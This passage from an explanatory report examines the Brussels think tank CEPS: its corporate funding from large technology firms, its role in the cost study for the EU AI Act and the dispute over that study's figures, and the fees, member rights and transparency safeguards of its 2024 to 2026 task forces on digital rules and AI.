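The study listed CEPS among 14 think tanks and policy groups with close ties to large technology companies. Google, Facebook and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS at the time of the 2018 task force, and the study's notes add Airbnb and Uber. Amazon's entry named three such organisations, but not CEPS. CERRE, Bruegel, the Transatlantic Policy Network and the European Policy Centre had the most links to the ten biggest technology lobbyists, so CEPS was not an extreme case.

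The 2020 article also criticised three think tanks, not including CEPS, for hiding their ties to companies. CEPS already published its members' names, so anyone who checked its website could have found a tie that a company had failed to declare.

Bank and colleagues conceded that not all funded think tanks argue their funders' case. They cited Bruegel, which had called for stricter merger control, and CERRE, which had published a "rather balanced" study of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law to limit the power of the largest online platforms. They contrasted these with a Google-sponsored study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, which put the cost of new platform rules at about EUR 85 billion before the Commission had published them. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, called it "ridiculous".

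CERRE had ties to eight of the ten companies, so in the study's own examples the number of funders did not reliably predict the content. Bank and colleagues argued that conflicts of interest can be subtle and affect a think tank's work in the medium term. That is plausible, but they gave no evidence of it for Bruegel or CERRE and did not assess any of CEPS's publications.

### The study for the AI Act and the dispute over costs

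CEPS then took on work for the Commission in which its corporate members' interests were directly at stake. With the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, it carried out a study to support the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act, the official analysis of what the proposed law would cost and achieve. Renda led the work. EUobserver mentioned the study among his roles but did not report what the Commission paid for it or which conflict-of-interest rules bound the contractors.

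A high estimate of costs would have helped companies that wanted a weaker law. One came from outside CEPS in July 2021, when Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy EUR 31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He added in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system could face costs of up to EUR 400,000. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank whose supporters included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft.

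In a September 2021 article, "Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act" (CEPS, 2021), CEPS disputed the estimate. It pointed out that the figures were based on its own study for the Commission and had led to headlines about a law that could cost Europe's economy USD 36 billion.

Much of the disagreement was about what to count. Mueller included the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check that its products meet the rules. This can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, so it could account for most of the EUR 400,000. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had such procedures and that counting them as a new cost would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Mueller said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk. Both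 points greatly affect the total, which is far larger if the cost applies to every company using AI than if it applies only to newcomers selling high-risk systems.

*What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, by Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson, discussed the Center's analysis and criticised parts of the Commission's own. It described the Center as a "high-profile US lobbyist". Haataja and Bryson wrote separately from CEPS, though Bryson had sat on the scientific board of its cybersecurity task force.

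The dispute is the best evidence from this period against the claim that CEPS follows its corporate members. Google, Facebook and Microsoft supported the organisation behind the high estimate and had also been paying CEPS, yet CEPS contradicted the estimate, even though it suited them. But CEPS was also defending its own study. The Commission had ordered that study, wanted the law to pass, and gave CEPS far more money than any technology company did.

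## Paid task forces on digital rules and AI, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act became law in 2024, and EU policy soon turned from writing digital rules to simplifying them and getting more organisations to use AI. CEPS set up three task forces on these questions. The first, from June 2025, dealt with liability for harm caused by AI. The second, announced in October 2025, looked for ways to simplify EU digital law. The third began in June 2026 and covers the Apply AI Strategy, the Commission's plan to spread the use of AI in European industry and government. Its prospectus describes in unusual detail what companies get for their fees.

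### The Apply AI task force

The Commission launched the Apply AI Strategy in October 2025 to promote AI in eleven sectors. CEPS's task force covers three of them: healthcare and pharmaceuticals, cars and transport, and government. CEPS planned three closed sessions for each sector between June and December 2026. The sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. CEPS will draft a final report and three policy briefs in January 2027, ask members for comments, and publish the report in February.

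Andrea Renda, now CEPS's director of research, coordinates the task force. At the launch, CEPS (2026) said the recommendations would feed into the Apply AI Alliance, the forum where the Commission consults industry and others on the strategy.

The agenda includes who should build Europe's computing infrastructure, how public bodies should buy AI and how much Europe should rely on its own technology. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, all corporate members of CEPS in 2025, sell cloud and AI services to governments and would gain or lose commercially from the answers.

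The agenda goes beyond what those companies want. In the prospectus, CEPS warns that governments may come to depend on outside vendors and lose the ability to oversee the systems they buy. It doubts that large data centres will suit industries that need smaller models, and it asks whether the strategy should put "humans first" instead of AI.

CEPS also seems to use the task force to find new members. Its 2025 list of corporate members includes no drug companies or carmakers, although two of the three tracks are aimed at those industries. CEPS asks applicants to send their forms to a research manager or to Laura Nicolas, its membership coordinator.

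### What it costs to take part

The prices below are before VAT. Public institutions pay EUR 3,200 for all three tracks as ordinary members and EUR 4,000 as non-members.

| Participant | One track | All three tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Company or business association, non-member | EUR 4,000 | EUR 10,000 |
| Corporate or association member | EUR 2,200 | EUR 5,500 |
| Premium corporate member | Free | Free |
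| Civil society group, non-member | EUR 400 | EUR 1,100 |
| Civil society group, member | EUR 250 | EUR 350 |
| Academics | Free | Free |

For all three tracks, a non-member company pays about nine times as much as a non-member civil society group. Among members, the ratio is almost sixteen to one. Critics could reasonably take the gap as evidence that companies pay for the task force, and CEPS could reasonably take it as evidence that it tries to keep the task force accessible to NGOs. A civil society group saves money by joining CEPS first, since the EUR 500 membership and the member's fee total EUR 850.

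Low fees may not attract many NGOs. CEPS's 2018 task force on AI charged NGOs EUR 300, yet none appeared among its members. Time is probably a greater obstacle than price. CEPS expects members to attend at least two of the three meetings in a track, and invites them to give presentations and comment on drafts. That is much easier for a company with a public affairs department than for an NGO with two people working on all of digital policy.

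Premium membership costs a company EUR 15,000 a year more than ordinary membership. The free task force places that come with it would cover the difference if the company joined three task forces a year at the price of this one, or six at the EUR 2,500 that CEPS charged corporate members for the one on digital law. CEPS lists seven task forces with start dates in 2025, on subjects ranging from space policy to Ukrainian agriculture. Few companies would want to join six, so most premium members are presumably also paying for the other benefits, such as a speaking slot at the annual conference.

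A single fee gives a company little leverage, because even EUR 10,000 is less than 0.2% of CEPS's 2024 income by either of the two available totals. If companies influence a task force, they are more likely to do so by taking part than by threatening to withdraw their money.

### Members' rights and CEPS's safeguards

Much of what CEPS offers members is access to policymakers at EU, national and regional level, and to draft analysis before publication. CEPS tells companies that they will understand where regulation and investment are going "before your competitors do". It promises participants in the car track a way "to shape priorities before positions harden", and it offers to discuss how participation can be "tailored to your organisation's strategic priorities". These are advertising claims, and the benefits may be smaller than promised.

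Influence over the results is a different matter, because CEPS pairs most of the members' rights with a limit.

| Stage | What members may do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Steer the research agenda of meetings and the content of discussions | CEPS appoints the chair and writes the background notes |
| Speakers | Help choose outside speakers | CEPS invites the speakers and aims for balance |
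| Drafts | Comment on drafts and submit written contributions | The rapporteurs approve and edit contributions |
| Recommendations | Contribute to the recommendations | The rapporteurs alone are responsible for the report |
| Publication | Receive credit in the report | CEPS lists all members and observers and states that members do not necessarily endorse the conclusions |

CEPS says on the task force's web page that members' contributions "do not determine its conclusions". A member company therefore has no veto and no right to have its wording included, and if a rapporteur rejects its proposal, the company can only complain or leave.

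The weakest of these limits concerns the agenda. CEPS's Integrity Statement, which governs its task forces, forbids members to determine "the agenda of meetings", but in the prospectus CEPS expects members to "steer the research agenda" of those meetings. These provisions are compatible if members can steer without having the final decision. However, the choice of questions can affect a report as much as the answers do. For example, a session on government AI could focus on how to buy systems faster or on when not to buy them, and the rapporteurs could write an honest report on whichever question the members preferred.

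CEPS is also unclear about who the authors are. In its launch notice, CEPS said that its own team would conduct all the research, but that participating organisations would be "credited as co-authors in the final deliverables". Yet according to the final report's disclaimer, the rapporteurs are solely responsible and members may not agree with the conclusions. Companies would get the prestige of authorship without having to defend the text. A list showing what each contributor had supplied would serve readers better.

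The largest gap in transparency concerns comments on drafts. The members' review in January 2027 will create a record of what funders objected to and what changed afterwards, but CEPS has not promised to publish the comments or explain how it dealt with them. The Commission publishes most of the replies to its public consultations, and CEPS could do the same with comments on drafts while keeping the meetings confidential.

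The members are also the only reviewers listed in the published timetable. The Integrity Statement requires strict quality control for significant research projects that CEPS did not win in open competition, usually including outside referees for larger projects. CEPS does not specify whether this rule covers task forces. An outside referee would be especially useful for a report that paying members have already read and commented on.

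### Sponsorship

In the Apply AI prospectus, CEPS also offers sponsorship to organisations that want "a leading role in shaping the Task Force's agenda and visibility". The prospectus does not give a price or explain what sponsors may do that ordinary members may not. In 2005, the Observatory noted that CEPS did not seem to let companies sponsor events or publications.

CEPS offers task force sponsors a larger say over the research agenda in return for money, which is hard to reconcile with its own rules. In its latest annual report, CEPS says it declines any donation that might compromise its independence "in setting our research priorities". CEPS may not see a contradiction, because a task force's agenda is narrower than the priorities of the whole institute. The safeguards for ordinary members do not mention sponsors.

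Researchers handle enquiries from sponsors. The prospectus names Katja Spanz and Artur Bogucki as contacts, while the web page directs sponsors to Renda. Spanz and Bogucki manage the task force across its three tracks, Bogucki is also a rapporteur for the car track, and Renda coordinates the whole project. For the task force on digital law, the contact for sponsors was J. Scott Marcus, one of its two chairs. This may simply reflect a small organisation in which researchers raise their own money, as they do at many institutes, but it means that someone who negotiates with a sponsor may later have to reject that sponsor's comments. Having membership or finance staff handle sponsorship would remove the problem at little cost.

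Under CEPS's 2.5% cap on corporate funding, a company that has paid the premium membership fee could still give roughly EUR 125,000 to EUR 160,000 a year in sponsorship, more than twelve times the full price of the Apply AI task force. There is no evidence that any sponsor has paid that much, or that the task force has a sponsor.

### The task force on simplifying digital law

Companies had more at stake in the task force on digital law because it dealt with rules already in force. CEPS's prospectus, *Next steps for EU law and regulation for the digital world*, counted 88 EU laws on digital matters, up from about 20 a dozen years earlier. The task force would consider changes to the most important of them, including the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data. It would also examine how the EU drafts and evaluates its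 laws.

Non-member companies paid EUR 5,000, corporate members half that and premium members nothing. Non-member civil society groups paid EUR 500. CEPS described the fee as covering organisational expenses, but its list of what the fee paid for began with "the research carried out by CEPS staff". The fees therefore helped fund the research behind the recommendations as well as the meetings.

CEPS's six large technology members had an unusually strong common interest in digital rules. The Commission had designated the owners of all six as "gatekeepers" in September 2023, which put them under the strictest duties in the Digital Markets Act. CEPS's argument that its many funders keep one another in check is weak on this subject, because all six would benefit from lighter duties. They would not agree on everything, since some also want the law to open up their rivals' services.

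Companies had a say in the project from the start. The timetable included an optional meeting at which CEPS and the participants would "discuss and finalise" the research objectives and "fix the exact agenda". This goes further than steering and comes close to what the Integrity Statement forbids. The meeting was also intended for identifying gaps in the membership, which could have helped correct an imbalance.

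CEPS made some effort to balance its questions. It asked whether the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, were each too burdensome or too permissive. It was less neutral about the GDPR, saying that many studies had found it burdensome and then asking whether there were less intrusive ways to protect privacy. On the task force's web page, CEPS ruled out "calling for new layers of regulation" and said it wanted simplification with as little loss of effectiveness as possible, so anyone who thought the EU needed another digital law would have had little to gain from joining.

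The task force on liability shows that CEPS does not always start from a position that suits technology companies. The Commission had withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, and CEPS's *The European approach to liability for the AI Age* described the absence of common liability rules as "a critical gap". Its concern was people and businesses harmed by AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Closing that gap would probably mean more obligations for companies that make or use AI.

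CEPS first planned the workshops on digital law for November 2025 to January 2026, if enough participants joined in time. It held them between January and April 2026, so recruitment may have been slow. It scheduled a public launch of the report for 4 September. In the invitation, CEPS described the participants only as industry stakeholders, academic experts and NGO representatives. It said its own authors had prepared the report but had tried to reflect the discussions as much as possible. The list of participants is therefore important, because if most of them came from companies, a faithful account of the discussions would lean towards companies even if no one interfered with the authors.

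### What CEPS discloses now

CEPS has promised to name the members and observers of the Apply AI task force in the final report and on its website. It made no such promise in the prospectus for the task force on digital law, where it said that the final report would also respect the Chatham House Rule. On a strict reading, that rule prevents naming the participants. CEPS did name the participants in its 2019 task force on AI in that group's report, but did not say who had paid what.

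The EU Transparency Register adds little information about this funding. The latest lobbying costs LobbyFacts lists for CEPS are for 2019, and both a task force fee and the largest sponsorship allowed under CEPS's own cap would fall well below the 10% threshold for naming contributors. In its older entry, CEPS said it provided research "without promoting the interests of any other organisation or company", but the Register's financial data could not support or refute this.

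Under CEPS's Integrity Statement, researchers must declare significant outside work, and what they earn from it, to the chair of the board each year. CEPS does not say that it publishes these declarations. The board supervises CEPS's independence policy, and CEPS describes its directors as independent. Most are former ministers, commissioners or senior officials. One of the 17, the former trade commissioner Cecilia Malmström, is a senior adviser at Covington & Burling, a law firm and corporate member of CEPS. There is no sign that this has affected any decision, but outsiders cannot see how the board handles conflicts of interest.

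### Overlap with work for the Commission

In 2021 CEPS worked on the AI Act under a Commission contract while technology companies were among its paying members. That overlap now appears looser. CEPS's 2025 income included money from 17 projects under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and six under its predecessor. Of the projects CEPS highlighted in its annual report, one, AIOLIA, directly concerns AI rules. It aims to turn the general principles of the AI Act and other AI regulation into practical ethics guidance for people who design AI systems.

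AIOLIA partly overlaps with both task forces, because the Apply AI sessions deal with complying with the AI Act and the task force on digital law considered how to change it. The overlap would matter more if the same researchers worked on AIOLIA and the task forces, or if the Commission had asked CEPS for advice on either task force's subject. None of the projects that CEPS highlighted for 2025 was a contract on the Apply AI Strategy or the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package for simplifying digital law.

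CEPS also has contact with the Commission outside its contracts. In January 2025 Renda gave the Commission's research department a keynote lecture on new methods of policymaking. According to CEPS, the Commission's industry department cited this work in a blueprint late that year. This standing makes a task force under Renda attractive to companies, but Renda could have earned it without corporate funding.

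### Criticism since 2024

Nobody appears to have publicly criticised either the Apply AI task force or the one on digital law. Recent critics have written about think tanks in general, as The Good Lobby did, or about CEPS's EU funding, as MCC Brussels did.

The campaigners who wrote about CEPS in the past still work on corporate lobbying more broadly. LobbyControl's *Lobby League 2026* (2026) found that 173 companies and industry associations each declare spending at least EUR 1 million a year on EU lobbying, for a total of EUR 381.75 million. It blames corporate lobbying for "loosening AI guardrails", among other things. A task force fee of a few thousand euros is trivial next to such budgets, which may help explain why campaigners have given these fees so little attention. The fee is also a low price for a large company if the task force's report is as widely cited in EU institutions as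 CEPS tells prospective members.
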